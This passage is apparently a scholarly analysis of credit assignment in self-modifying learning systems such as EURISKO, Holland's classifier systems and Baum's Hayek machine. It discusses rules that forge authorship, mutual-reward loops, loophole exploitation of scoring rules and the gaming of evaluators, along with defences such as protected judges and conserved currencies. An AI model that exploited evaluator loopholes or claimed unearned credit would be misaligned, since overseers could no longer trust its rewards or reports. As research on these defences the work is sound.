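A mutual-reward loop avoids the free-rider problem because each rule pays only the rule that pays it. Suppose rules A and B each lose 10 percent of their worth per cycle and gain an amount equal to 20 percent of the other's. If a and b are their worths now, their worths in the next cycle are:

a′ = 0.9a + 0.2b

b′ = 0.9b + 0.2a

Adding the two lines shows that the total grows by 10 percent each cycle. Subtracting them shows that the difference shrinks by 30 percent each cycle, so an unequal pair soon evens out. From then on, the worth of each grows by 10 percent a cycle, or about a thousandfold in 73 cycles.

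If A and B start at 700 alongside 50 honest rules that stay at 700, their share of all worth rises from about 4 percent to about 98 percent over those 73 cycles. A forger that signs everything could never get beyond half by itself. The loop can go further because it doesn't depend on any rule's finds. EURISKO's ceiling would stop the pair after four cycles, at 1,000 each, and leave it with 5 or 6 percent of the total. As with forgers, the ceiling limits each pair's worth but not the number of pairs.

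The two rules need not reward each other equally. Suppose each rule loses 10 percent of its worth per cycle, while A adds 40 percent of its worth to B and B adds 10 percent of its worth to A. The pair still ends up growing by 10 percent a cycle. Growth depends on the product of the two reward rates. At this rate of loss, the pair grows if the product is above 0.01 (10 percent times 10 percent) and fades if it is below. If either rule adds nothing to the other, the product is zero and the pair fades.

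A ring of three or thirty rules, each adding 20 percent of its worth to the next, also settles into growth of 10 percent a cycle. A check for pairs of rules that favor each other would miss these longer loops.

A ban on direct self-reward would not stop such a loop, because no rule in it raises its own worth. Each step also looks like an ordinary case of one heuristic rating another highly, which EURISKO needed in order to improve its heuristics. The fault becomes visible only when someone traces the rewards around the loop and sees that nothing useful entered it. The growth depends on each reward creating new worth without reducing the giver's own, which is why Miller and Drexler wanted a conserved currency.

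The March 1981 log contains a feedback loop that could not grow without limit. When H1 made a conjecture, it set the conjecture's worth by averaging two numbers. One measured how close the success rate of the concept under study was to one in ten, and the other was the average of H1's worth and the concept's. If good conjectures then raised H1's worth, H1 would be helping to raise its own worth. But H1's worth made up only a quarter of the result. An average also can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so rules that average worth are much safer in this respect than rules that add to it.

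The journalist Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, describes a simpler kind of loop in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). EURISKO sometimes produced a mutant heuristic that did little except trigger itself again and again. This account appeared four years before Miller and Drexler mentioned infinite loops, and it gives a clearer idea of what those loops may have been. Such a rule is a parasite, but it takes the system's time directly by triggering itself, and needs no worth to do so. The account therefore strengthens the evidence that EURISKO produced parasites in more than one way, but it adds no evidence of mutual reward.

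### What the argument requires

A rule that rewards itself spreads only if three conditions hold. The program must be able to produce such a rule when it varies its existing ones. The benefit must last, through copies of the rule or through its continuing influence. And the mechanism that assigns worth must not check what the rule did.

A rule in EURISKO could have lasting influence because it kept its worth from one task to the next. EURISKO also made altered copies of successful rules. Under one heuristic Lenat mentions, an operator used successfully many times is worth generalizing. This heuristic led EURISKO to make its failed variant of H12. A rule with a forged record of success could have met the same condition.

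In the March run, EURISKO made five variants of H1 within the first 27 tasks, and they seem to have started with about the same worth as H1. H1's worth was 703, and the tasks to study the variants had priorities of 702 or 703, which fits an average of 703 and the usual 700. If EURISKO generally gave variants about the same worth as the original rule, a variant of H59 would have started near 999 before it had put its name on anything. It is unknown whether H59 ever had variants, so the evidence supports its lasting influence but does not show that it was copied.

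H59's existence proves that EURISKO's methods of variation could produce a self-rewarding rule. These methods were also more powerful than random mutation. When Lenat used the program to simulate the evolution of animals, random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics could change several related traits at once and progressed quickly. Guided mutation could therefore produce a trick that needs two or three changes together.

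EURISKO was also good at finding loopholes in other people's scoring rules. In the war game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the number aboard to the next lower power of ten. The program designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 aboard, which was still enough. Lenat was happy with this because he wanted to win. But a search that finds loopholes in a game's rules may well find them in the program's own rules for awarding worth.

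The people working on the project also knew early on that a heuristic could apply to itself. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (April 1980) gives the example of a rule that destroys any unit whose statistics take too much effort to keep, and notes that the rule might one day apply to itself.

The condition about checking is the most interesting because EURISKO did check its rules in several ways. It even invented two slots to record how often a heuristic's step for making conjectures had run and how often that step had ended in an error. Records like these can reveal rules that break down, but a rule that forges signatures can run without errors. H59's rise shows that EURISKO lacked an effective check on signatures.

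An outside test of results would help only in part. In the war game, a fleet won or lost its simulated battles, and a rule could not make a bad design win by claiming credit for it. Self-reward should therefore be less common there than in mathematics or the study of heuristics, where the program itself judged what was interesting. Lenat describes H59 in his account of the study of heuristics, which fits this expectation, but a single case can't confirm it. Battles also tested only whether a design was good, not which rule produced it, so a rule could still have falsely claimed credit for winning designs.

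EURISKO thus met all the conditions in the case of one rule that forged authorship. Kickbacks and mutual-reward loops were also possible, since rules could rate one another and change one another's records, but Lenat reports no example of either. This is only weak evidence that they never occurred, because two rules that raised each other's ratings from 700 to 800 would have been easy to miss.

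## Protecting the judge or conserving the currency

Lenat dealt with H59 by putting some of EURISKO's code where the rules could not change it. Miller and Drexler thought this gave up too much. They proposed leaving the rules free to judge one another and paying them in a currency that no rule could create.

### What frozen code blocks

A protected evaluator stops a rule from rewriting the code that judges it, but H59 altered only the record of discoverers. If Lenat had frozen only the code, H59 would still have reached 999, so the record needs protection too.

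Protecting the authorship record need not have been very hard. EURISKO's innermost loop ran one heuristic at a time and recorded the units each one created, so protected code in that loop could have written every authorship entry itself and rejected entries from anywhere else. Lenat does not say whether his protected code did this. Doing so would still have left a smaller loophole, since a rule could earn an authorship entry by making a trivial change to another rule's conjecture.

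Preventing mutual-reward loops requires freezing much more of the system. If a programmer protects all but two of the heuristics that assign worth, those two can still reward each other. Miller and Drexler therefore object that a frozen level prevents parasites only if it contains everything that assigns worth. That would include much of EURISKO, because its heuristics routinely assigned worth, as H1 did to its conjectures. Freezing them all would largely turn EURISKO back into AM, whose standards stayed as Lenat first wrote them.

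EURISKO's work on microchips suggests that a frozen judge could stop working when the system changes how it represents devices. One of EURISKO's criteria for an interesting device was having fewer components. As the devices grew, the Parts slot, which listed a device's components, became overloaded, and EURISKO split it into separate slots for gates, doped regions and so on. A frozen judge that counted the entries in Parts would not have found that slot on the new devices. EURISKO could have kept a function that rebuilt the old list from the new slots, but then the rules could have edited that function. A rule that made it return a shorter list would have improved the rating of the rule's own devices without changing the judge.

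### Who judges the judge

The natural reply to Miller and Drexler is that the rules must be unable to change at least one standard, because otherwise nobody can tell a better judge from a more lenient one. They weaken their own objection by conceding that Lenat's protected heuristics "were not really immune from evolution", since he varied and selected them himself. On this view, EURISKO's standards could improve, but only as fast as one person could revise them. This limit is still a drawback, though a smaller one than their objection suggests.

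Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, speed up the revision but keep a fixed standard. They evolve AI agents together with the AI judges that score them. In each stage, one frozen judge scores all the agents while rival judges evolve. The program then compares the judges on a fixed set of cases with known answers, and a rival takes over only if it does better. Finally, the program erases every score that depended on the old judge, so an agent that owed its lead to that judge's mistakes loses it.

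The fixed cases limit how much damage a bad replacement can do. Let Q be a judge's true score on those cases, and suppose that every estimate of Q is off by at most η. Then

Q(new judge) ≥ Q(old judge) − 2η

If the estimates are accurate to within 2 percentage points, a new judge can be at most 4 points worse than the one it replaces. The guarantee covers only the fixed cases, and a judge might do well on them but be too lenient about new kinds of work. In some of their searches, Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new judges for rejecting work that the replaced judge had accepted.

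On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the coding agent from this search solved 82.1 percent of the held-out tasks, against 75.0 percent for the agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. This gives some support to Miller and Drexler's view that evolving judges are worth having. But this search had an additional judge, a code reviewer, and some of the gain may come from adding a judge rather than from the reviewer's evolution. The benchmark's own tests and the scoring code stayed fixed throughout.

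Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, looked at several systems that revise their evaluators and found that all of them check an improved evaluator against something external, such as a benchmark, a proof checker or human judgment. Their own experiment gives a good reason for this. Their system writes programs that check whether an agent has correctly completed a task with computer files. Across 30 tasks, these checkers agreed with an independent verifier on all 141 test cases the system had made itself, but on only 113 of 122 results that agents later produced. The checkers accepted three results that the verifier rejected, apparently because the checks were incomplete and not because an agent had tried to fool them. The system corrected all three mistakes after the verifier had identified them.

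Miller and Drexler also keep an outside standard. They apply it only to finished work and leave everything before that to the rules.

### A market version of EURISKO

In a proposed market version of EURISKO, money replaces worth. A heuristic pays for the processing time and storage it uses, and it pays other heuristics for their help. It sets its price high enough to cover these costs plus a royalty for the heuristics that created it. If it has several creators, they hold shares in it and divide the royalty as they agreed beforehand.

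For example, an outside funder might pay 100 units for a good chip design. Rule A delivers the design after spending 30 units on processing and paying rule B 25 for a simulation, which leaves 45 for A and its creators. B spends 15 of its 25 on processing, and its two creators split the other 10 as a royalty, 6 to 4, under their agreement. The 45 units that A and B spent on processing go back to the funder, who can offer them again as a reward.

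In this scheme, a rule judges another favorably by paying for its services, and it loses money if it judges badly. In EURISKO, as far as Lenat's account shows, a rule lost nothing directly by giving a high rating. The outside funder only has to decide which end results to reward, so no one has to freeze the criteria for intermediate results or for the rules that judge them.

Something still has to choose the judges. Miller and Drexler's companion paper *Markets and Computation* (1988) considers a program that relies on a second program to choose its suppliers, and perhaps on a third to choose the second. The chain can end with a choice that the creator builds in. No program has to be the final judge, because different programs start with different built-in choices and those with poor ones tend to go out of business.

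Keeping accounts takes computation, and for very small transactions this can outweigh the benefit. A EURISKO heuristic was supposed to run for about a minute, so charging for each run would have added little overhead. Charging separately for each of the short pieces of code inside a heuristic would have been wasteful. Miller and Drexler expect small components to form "firms" that divide their income by simple rules. A parasite might do well inside such a firm, because H59 exploited just this kind of crude rule for sharing credit. But the firm would bear the loss and might lose its customers to a better-run competitor.

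### Why a closed loop goes broke

A conserved currency defeats mutual-reward loops because money passed around a loop never increases. Suppose two rules start with 700 units each and pay each other for worthless services, while processing charges take 10 percent of their funds each cycle. After n cycles they have

1,400 × 0.9ⁿ

After 22 cycles they have 138 units left, less than a tenth of what they started with. In the earlier example of mutual reward, the pair could create worth, and their total would have grown about eightfold in the same time.

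Each payment only moves currency from one balance to another, so the loop's total doesn't grow, however much the two pay each other. The same is true of a loop with thirty members. Miller and Drexler regard this as the main strength of their remedy, because nobody has to find the loop or decide which rules belong to it. The harm a loop can do is also limited, since without outside income it can never buy more than 1,400 units' worth of processing, however fast it spends.

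Multiplying doesn't help a parasite under a conserved currency either, because ten copies have to share the funds of the original. By contrast, the round robin, a common scheduling method described in *Markets and Computation*, gives every process an equal turn, so a process that starts nine copies of itself gets ten turns instead of one. A ceiling on worth, like EURISKO's, has a similar weakness.

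A loop can survive if it keeps receiving currency from outside. If each cycle's charges take 10 percent of the balance, an income of 14 units a cycle will sustain a balance of 140 indefinitely. Miller and Drexler acknowledge that a productive rule may support a useless one without detecting it. They expect competition to reduce this waste, because a rule that pays for something it doesn't need is at a disadvantage against rivals that don't.

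Conservation is equally hard on honest rules that are slow to produce anything. If each microchip design has an independent 1-in-500 chance of being interesting, roughly the rate Lenat reported, a rule with enough money to test 500 designs has a 37 percent chance of running out before it finds a good one. With enough money for 1,500, the risk falls to 5 percent. Some promising rules would therefore need investors. In Miller and Drexler's scheme, meta-heuristics can fill this role, supporting a rule through a long unprofitable period in return for a share of its later income. How well this works depends on how well the investors can tell a slow rule from a useless one.

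### Forgery inside a conserved economy

Conserving the currency does not by itself stop forged authorship. Suppose a funder pays a fixed 100 units for each find and the program splits the money equally among all named creators. If one rule made the find and nine others falsely signed it, each gets 10 units. The forgers take 90 of the 100 units, even though no new currency was created.

Forgery could do more harm here than in EURISKO. If the find took 30 units of processing, its discoverer loses 20 units on it. Three forgers are enough to make discovery unprofitable, since they reduce the discoverer's share to 25 units. The productive rules then run out of currency, leaving the forgers with only their savings, which storage charges eventually use up.

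Miller and Drexler's scheme therefore needs records that no rule can forge, as well as shares that the creators agree on before the money arrives. Much of the protection for records comes from encapsulation, which means that one program cannot read or change another's contents and can communicate with it only if it has access. *Markets and Computation* allows three ways to get access: a program can have it from its creator, receive it in a message from a program that already has it, or create the other program itself. Under these rules, H59 could not have added its name to a conjecture without first getting the right to do so. Even with that right, it would have received no royalties under a prior agreement on shares.

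Miller and Drexler also give every program a right to a trademark, an identity it can attach to its products and no other program can use. This prevents a rule from selling poor work under a respected name, but it does not prevent what H59 did, which was to put its own name on other rules' work. A plagiarist might buy a conjecture once and sell copies under its own trademark. *Markets and Computation* recognizes that information often spreads without further reward to its creators, and suggests selling services based on knowledge instead of the knowledge itself. That could work for a rule that simulates battles, but it is harder for a conjecture, which is useful mainly because others can read it.

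Agreeing on shares in advance doesn't make them fair. The companion paper quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's 1961 objection that if a complex task involves a million decisions, giving each a millionth of the credit will make learning hopelessly slow. Miller and Drexler reply that rules can start with simple ways of dividing income and that competition will reward those that develop better ones. This seems reasonable for two or three creators. For discoveries like AM's, which drew on dozens of heuristics, negotiating the shares might use more resources than the discovery was worth.

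Running the rules on several machines without mutual trust adds a further difficulty. *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000) argues that every new kind of contract between suspicious parties then in effect needs its own cryptographic protocol, and that designing one each time is too expensive. On a single trusted machine, protected access and unforgeable identifiers can secure such contracts without encryption.

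All these protections must come from the programming language or the operating system. A secure market written as ordinary Lisp inside EURISKO would have failed, because rules with access to the underlying Lisp could have bypassed it. Miller and Drexler depend on protected code as much as Lenat did, but their code protects different things.

| | Protected evaluator | Conserved currency |
|---|---|---|
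| What the rules cannot change | the code that assigns worth | balances, ownership and identities |
| Who judges intermediate work | the protected code | other rules, with their own money |
| Who judges finished work | the protected code | outside funders |
| Who can revise the standards | the programmer | the rules for intermediate work, the funders for finished work |

The market leaves more of the program free to improve than Lenat's remedy does. Its fixed part also does not define what makes a heuristic good, so it should go out of date more slowly. But Lenat's remedy was much easier to build, which mattered for a program that one research group ran and checked by hand.

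### What the market leaves unsolved

Miller and Drexler list problems that their rules would not solve, including fraud, monopoly, economy-wide booms and slumps, and the supply of public goods.

Fraud here means a sale in which a false promise leads the buyer to pay for something worthless. To prohibit it, the system would have to understand every promise one program can make to another and recognize when a program has broken one. The system relies on wary buyers instead. A buyer that has received bad service can go elsewhere and warn others, and a rating service can spread the cost of checking over many buyers.

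Warnings about bad sellers work poorly if a seller can easily take a new name, so *Markets and Computation* favors good reputations that a program has to earn. A new program can still get its first customers by depositing money that it will forfeit if its service is bad. Warnings would also work poorly in EURISKO, which gave each variant of a rule its own name, so a dishonest rule's offspring would start with a clean record.

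A monopoly could arise if only one rule could simulate battles, since that rule could then charge whatever its customers could afford. Detecting this automatically would require definitions of an industry and of unfair practice. Miller and Drexler suggest building computational markets without safeguards against monopolies and seeing whether any appear.

Public goods bring back the free-rider problem, though Miller and Drexler knew of no strong example in a computational market. EURISKO's new kinds of slot may be one. Lenat thought inventing slots was among the most important things the program could do in the long run, because a good set of slots makes new ideas easier to express. A new slot would benefit many rules, including those that had paid nothing toward it. Its inventor could charge a fee for each use, but reading a slot is such a small operation that the accounting might cost more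 than the fee.

Miller and Drexler hardly discuss the most serious gap, which is that the most profitable trick is to deceive the outside funder, because money enters the system only when the funder pays for a result. Conserving the currency does not prevent this, since the payment is real money from outside, like any other reward. They write that the market will select heuristics for their ability to meet the funder's criteria. If those criteria have a loophole, the market will also select heuristics that find it, much as EURISKO found the loophole in the war game's rule about crews.

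Even a small error rate can support a parasite. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the checkers accepted 3 of the 75 results that the outside verifier rejected, or 4 percent. At that error rate, a funder that paid 100 units per accepted result would pay an average of 4 units for each worthless submission. Any rule that could produce them for less than that would make a profit. The error rate would probably rise over time, since the surviving rules would be those whose bad work was hardest to recognize. A human funder can change the criteria or refuse to pay, but only after someone has detected the deception, which in H59's case took close monitoring.

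Miller and Drexler offer much of this as hypotheses to be tested. They acknowledge in *Markets and Computation* that no programming language for large shared systems yet let programs own and trade processing time in the way their proposal required. Their market version of EURISKO existed only on paper, although other researchers built simpler programs whose rules paid one another. They recommend the test that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his tournaments of cooperating and defecting programs, which is to run the system and let outsiders enter their own programs.

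## Experiments with rules that pay each other

Programs whose rules paid one another already existed when Miller and Drexler proposed a market version of EURISKO. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had designed them and called them classifier systems. A classifier is a rule with a condition and an action. The action usually posts a short message to a list shared by all the rules, and another rule whose condition matches the message gets a chance to act next. Each rule has a number called its strength, which serves the same purpose as worth in EURISKO. A genetic algorithm, a search method that Holland also invented, makes new rules by copying, mixing and altering the strong ones.

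### The bucket brigade

Classifier systems have the same credit-assignment problem as EURISKO, because the rule that collects a reward often depends on rules that acted earlier. Holland's solution, in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (1985), treats each rule as a middleman that buys from the rules before it and sells to the rules after it.

At each step, every rule whose condition fits the posted messages makes a bid:

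bid = c × r × s

Here, s is the rule's strength, r measures how specific its condition is, and c is a constant such as 1/8. Specific rules bid more because a rule that needs more information is more likely to suit the situation. The highest bidders act, and each loses the amount it bid, which is split equally among the rules whose messages made it eligible. On the next step, the rules that have just acted may receive bids in the same way. When the outside world gives a reward, all the rules active then share it equally.

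Suppose rules A, B and C act in that order, each starting with a strength of 100 and bidding a tenth of it. A responds to a message from outside, so its payment leaves the chain. C's action earns an outside reward of 50.

In the first round, each rule pays 10. A gets 10 from B, B gets 10 from C, and C collects 50, so only C gains. In the second round, C bids 14, so B gains 4.

| | A | B | C | Total |
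|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| After round 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 | 340 |
| After round 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 | 380 |

A first gains strength in the third round, when B's bid of 10.4 increases A's strength by 0.4. If the rounds continue, all three rules approach a strength of 500. Each then bids 50, and the amount leaving the chain through A equals the amount entering through C.

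Total strength rises only when the outside world supplies a reward. Two rules that did nothing but trigger each other would pass the same strength back and forth, so they could not grow the way a mutual-reward loop in EURISKO could have. They would not run out of strength either, because Holland's 1985 formulas deduct nothing for processing time.

### Free riders in the brigade

Holland considered a rule that would "parasitize" another rule, C. The parasite posts the right message to trigger C and collect C's bid, but it has not done the work in the outside world that C needs. Because C also checks the state of the world, it often fails to act, and the parasite loses its own bid and gets nothing back.

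Holland concludes that the parasite will weaken until it can no longer compete. In the example above, suppose C bids 50 and responds to the parasite one time in five. The parasite then earns an average of 10 per attempt, and its strength settles at 100, the level at which it also bids 10 per attempt. An honest supplier settles at 500 and outbids it. The parasite loses its influence, but it never runs out of strength because its bids shrink as it weakens.

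This argument works only if the parasite acts alone. Holland mentions but leaves aside a more interesting case, in which the parasite and the honest rule are active together. The honest rule does the useful work, C responds every time, and the two suppliers split C's payment. Each gets 25 and settles at a strength of 250, so the parasite ends up as strong as the rule it depends on. Like H59, it has added itself to a list of contributors, and the payment formula doesn't take into account what it contributed.

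Rules can exploit outside rewards in the same way. Eric Baum and Igor Durdanovic make this criticism in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000). Since the active rules share each reward, no rule has a clear claim to it, and a rule can profit by being active at the right moment even if its action does harm. Suppose C alone would earn 50, and a meddling rule reduces the reward to 30 by acting alongside it. Each gets 15, so the meddling rule gains 15, C loses 35, and the system as a whole loses 20. Idle rules that do no harm would still reduce C's share, just as forgers reduce the real creators' shares when named creators split a fixed payment.

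Holland gives such a rule a legitimate use. In one of his examples, a general "going home" rule stays active from the start of the journey to the end. Because it is active when the reward comes, it gets a share. The next time the plan runs, it can pass part of that share to the rule that began the plan, so the early rule gets credit sooner. But the going-home rule gets its share for being active throughout, so a rule that stayed active without linking anything together would get the same share.

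Without help of this kind, strength travels back one rule per round, and the amounts shrink quickly. In a chain of ten rules with the numbers used above, the first rule would gain nothing until the tenth round, and then only 0.00000004. Early rules that do necessary work can therefore disappear before any credit reaches them. A free rider at the end of the chain gets its share at once, so it looks successful even though it is useless.

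Neither Holland's paper nor Baum and Durdanovic's criticism describes an actual parasite in a classifier system. Researchers did report that long chains would not form. Stewart Wilson, another early builder of classifier systems, warned of this in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* (1987) and suggested organizing rules in levels so that every chain of payments could stay short. According to Baum and Durdanovic, a 1989 critical review by Wilson and David Goldberg found that classifier systems rarely kept chains of more than a few rules stable. Free riders might have contributed, but slow payment alone could explain the instability.

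### Rewarding accuracy instead of income

Wilson's XCS, introduced in 1995, changed how rules are selected to reproduce. Each rule forecasts the reward that will follow if the system takes the action the rule recommends. Rules reproduce according to how accurate their forecasts are, regardless of the size of the reward. The program still uses the forecasts to choose its actions.

The change matters most for rules that are right only some of the time. Suppose rule G recommends turning left in every room of a maze, which earns 1,000 in half the rooms and nothing in the others. Rule H recommends turning right only in the rooms where left fails, and always earns 400. G averages 500, so a program that judges rules by average income ranks G higher, even in the rooms where it earns nothing. *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* (Smith, 2008) makes a related point in economic terms,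 that classifiers are generally indifferent to risk. In XCS, G's best forecast is 500, which is wrong by 500 every time, whereas H can forecast 400 exactly, so H breeds and G does not.

A rule in XCS cannot improve its chances just by collecting more reward, because it is judged on how accurately it predicts that reward. Under this scheme, H59 would have raised the reward it had to predict by putting its name on other rules' conjectures, but it would not have become a better predictor. The scheme offers less protection if a rule can control when it receives undeserved credit, because the rule could then predict that credit accurately. XCS makes this harder by having the program itself compute both the reward and the accuracy, and by crediting only rules that recommended the action the program took.

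A rule whose predictions of failure are always correct can also thrive in XCS. Such rules help the program avoid bad actions, but they can fill up the population. A program like EURISKO, whose purpose was discovery, would have needed something else to direct it toward good conjectures.

XCS also has no currency. After each step, the program moves the forecasts of the responsible rules toward the reward received plus a discounted estimate of future reward, and no other rule loses anything. A fixed formula evaluates the rules, which makes it a protected evaluator in the sense used here. XCS shows that rules can learn sequences of actions without a conserved currency, but it does not test whether conservation keeps parasites out, because there are no payments to corrupt.

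### Conserved credit and the Hayek machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber took the opposite course and made the rules for exchanging credit stricter. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), which proposes new markets of this kind and traces their history, credits his work of 1987 and 1989 with changing Holland's scheme to let agents set their own bids and to require the system to conserve credit. Holland's rules bid a fixed fraction of their strength, so a strong rule had to bid high even when its expected reward was low.

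In their simplest form, Holland's payments between rules already conserved strength. But strength could still be created elsewhere, such as in the allotment given to a newly bred rule, which Holland does not discuss in his 1985 paper. Requiring conservation across the whole system prevents this too. However, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh mention no run in which Schmidhuber switched conservation off, so his scheme is evidence only that he thought conservation was important.

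Eric Baum's Hayek machine provides much better evidence. Baum named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people act on knowledge that no single person has. He presented the first version in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) and published a fuller account in 1999. He argued that a new agent could enter the machine's market only if it could expect to do better than its direct competitors.

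Baum and Durdanovic's 2000 version is a collection of small programs, called agents, each with some money. The agents trade a single puzzle in its current state. In each auction, every agent tries out its moves on a copy of the puzzle and estimates what the result would be worth. It bids that estimate or all the money it has, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, makes its moves on the real puzzle, and puts it up for sale again. Whoever owns the puzzle when it is solved collects the reward.

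The economy follows three rules, for which Baum and Durdanovic cite Miller and Drexler. Everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, and in a trade one agent receives exactly what the other pays. An owner can avoid selling by outbidding the others, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

The rules for new agents are equally strict. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy its starting money from its own funds. In return, it gets a tenth of the copy's profits and a small fixed amount. If the copy's money falls below the starting sum, the program deletes the copy and returns its remaining money to the parent. The starting sum is initially zero, so the first money in the economy has to come from solving a puzzle.

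### How the money moves

Baum and Durdanovic print the bids for one solution of Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to let a marked car out. Four agents solved puzzle 20 together. The profits follow from the bids, leaving aside taxes and the parents' shares:

| Agent | Paid for the puzzle | Received | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1052 | 6.75 | 7.37 | 0.62 |
| A1011 | 7.37 | 9.21 | 1.84 |
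| A1006 | 9.21 | 13.74 | 4.53 |
| A1198 | 13.74 | 13.00 | −0.74 |

The last agent also won the next auction and paid itself. The reward for the puzzle was 13. The first agent's bid of 6.75 left the economy, so together the agents gained the difference, 6.25. The last agent bid slightly too much and lost money on this puzzle, but it was making a profit on others.

A useless agent would have had trouble finding a place in this chain. It could have bought the puzzle from A1006 for 13.74, but the next buyer would probably not have paid more for a puzzle it hadn't improved. H59 could add its name to a finished conjecture for free, whereas an agent in the Hayek machine has to buy the work of earlier agents at a price that other agents are also willing to pay.

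Agents called closers are a good example. They evolved in Blocks World, where the program has to copy a stack of colored blocks and then announce that it is done. It can move only the top block of a stack and has two spare stacks. A correct copy earns a reward equal to the height of the stack, and a wrong copy earns nothing. While other agents remove wrong blocks or stack right ones, a closer only announces the end and collects the entire reward. But closers have to compete to buy the completed stack. If a stack of 100 blocks pays 100 and a closer buys it for 99, the closer keeps 1 and the agent before it gets 99. That agent also paid for what it bought, so the money passes back to the agents that did the work.

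### What the Hayek machine solved

In Blocks World, the evolved agents solved nearly all problems with goal stacks 100 blocks high. In the best run, they also solved almost 90 percent of those with 200 blocks. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence on such a problem, with no reward until the end. A neural network trained by a standard method on an easier version reached stacks of eight blocks, and genetic programming, which evolves whole programs instead of a market of small ones, reached four or five.

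The agents in these runs had an important aid, an instruction that counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, they managed stacks of about 50 blocks. When Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that chose at random between two pieces of code, the agents consistently developed the counting instruction themselves. However, this version ran so slowly that it had reached only 20 blocks after a week.

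Results on other puzzles were more modest. In one set of runs, the agents learned to restore a Rubik's cube 80 percent of the time after 20 random quarter turns and 40 percent of the time after 30. Across all runs, they solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles, but never more than nine in a single run. Genetic programming solved none of the original Rush Hour puzzles.

The money rules do not fully explain this. An earlier version with a similar market but much simpler rules could solve large Blocks World problems only if Baum also rewarded partial progress. Another version, whose agents used a language resembling machine code, did not work well at all. The agents' language therefore made a large difference, so a comparison with classifier systems, which used a simple language, is weak evidence about the effect of conservation alone.

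The accounting that keeps parasites out of this market also makes some good programs unstable. An agent survives only if, on average, it sells for more than it paid, so bids have to rise along the chain. A human programmer might give a high bid to an urgent rule that acts early and a lower bid to the routine rule that follows. The early rule would then go broke, even if both rules were useful.

### Runs with the money rules broken

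Baum and Durdanovic also tested what happened when they broke their own rules. They report that whenever a run allowed agents to create money, the system learned to exploit this, and the agents stopped cooperating to solve problems. Some runs created money by giving new agents a starting sum from outside instead of from a parent. A bug in the code also created money "more than once". These accidents resemble H59 more closely than any planned test does, because the agents found an opening that the programmers had not meant to leave.

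Starting money from outside could support a parasite. Suppose each newcomer arrives with 10 units and bids too much, as untested agents often do. A parasite could buy the puzzle cheaply, make no useful move, and sell it to a newcomer for most of those 10 units. When the newcomer went broke, the program would create another with a fresh 10. The parasite would prosper as long as newcomers kept arriving, whether or not anyone solved the puzzle. If parents had to supply the 10 units, those whose newcomers overbid would lose the money each time and soon be too poor to create more.

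This mechanism is possible, but Baum and Durdanovic don't describe it. They report that agents exploited the new money, but not how many runs there were, what the scores were, or what the agents did. Their paper is still the best evidence so far for conservation, because they report what happened when conservation failed in a system that otherwise worked. The evidence would be stronger with a graph of problems solved beside one of money created.

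Losing money too fast was just as destructive to the economy. Agents paid a tax of about a millionth of a unit for each instruction they ran. When Baum and Durdanovic set such charges too high, the economy collapsed, leaving more or less random agents. Miller and Drexler rely on a charge for processing time to gradually eliminate useless rules, but such a charge can also eliminate useful ones.

To test the rule on property, they changed the auction so that an agent's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, a procedure Wilson had used in a simplified classifier system. They kept everything else the same, including the conservation of money. The agents in these runs never solved Blocks World problems of more than six blocks, even with the counting instruction, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

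A random auction weakens ownership because an owner can no longer refuse to sell. Suppose the owner bids 13 to keep a nearly finished puzzle and 13 other agents bid 1 each. The owner has an even chance of losing the puzzle for 1 unit. The buyer can do nothing and still have an even chance of selling it back for 13 in the next auction. If both sales happen, the idle agent takes 12 units from the productive one, although the total amount of money stays the same.

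These runs failed even though money was conserved, so conservation alone is not enough. It is less clear whether they failed because agents exploited the random auctions. Random auctions also let poor movers act more often, which would make long solutions hard to complete even if no agent exploited the auctions. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could let the random winner make its move but pay the owner a fair price for the puzzle.

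### Paying the agents that create agents

In some runs, Baum and Durdanovic allowed special agents to write new ones, much as EURISKO's meta-heuristics wrote heuristics. These creation agents did not bid on the puzzle, but instead earned royalties of a tenth of the profits of the agents they made, plus a small fixed amount. If a creation agent had modified an existing agent, it split the royalty equally with the holders of rights in the original. The program recorded which agent had made which, so no agent could claim credit for another's work.

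This is close to the royalty system that Miller and Drexler proposed for EURISKO, except that the shares came from a fixed formula instead of negotiation. After a week of computing, runs with creation agents did 30 to 50 percent better than a control in which the program replaced each agent they wrote with a random mutation. So royalties helped the system keep creation agents that made better agents. But matching patterns in other agents' code took so much time that the scheme did no better overall than the simpler one without creation agents.

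A fixed royalty formula still leaves room for plagiarism. A creation agent could copy a profitable agent, change the bid slightly, and get half of the royalty on the near copy. The copy would have to outbid the original to earn anything, which reduces its profit and therefore the royalty, but copying takes so little design work that even a small royalty might make it worthwhile. Baum and Durdanovic report no such case, but they found the behavior of some creation agents hard to interpret, so plagiarism by these agents could have gone unnoticed.

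### Better auctions and divided property

Later theoretical work on these markets has focused on whether they choose good actions. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report that in 2020 Chang and colleagues changed the auction to a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If two agents value a puzzle at 13 and 9 and bid those amounts, the first wins and pays 9. It has no reason to bid below 13, since a lower bid would not reduce the price and might let the other agent win. In the Hayek machine's auction, an agent pays what it bids, so it profits only by bidding less than the puzzle is worth to it.

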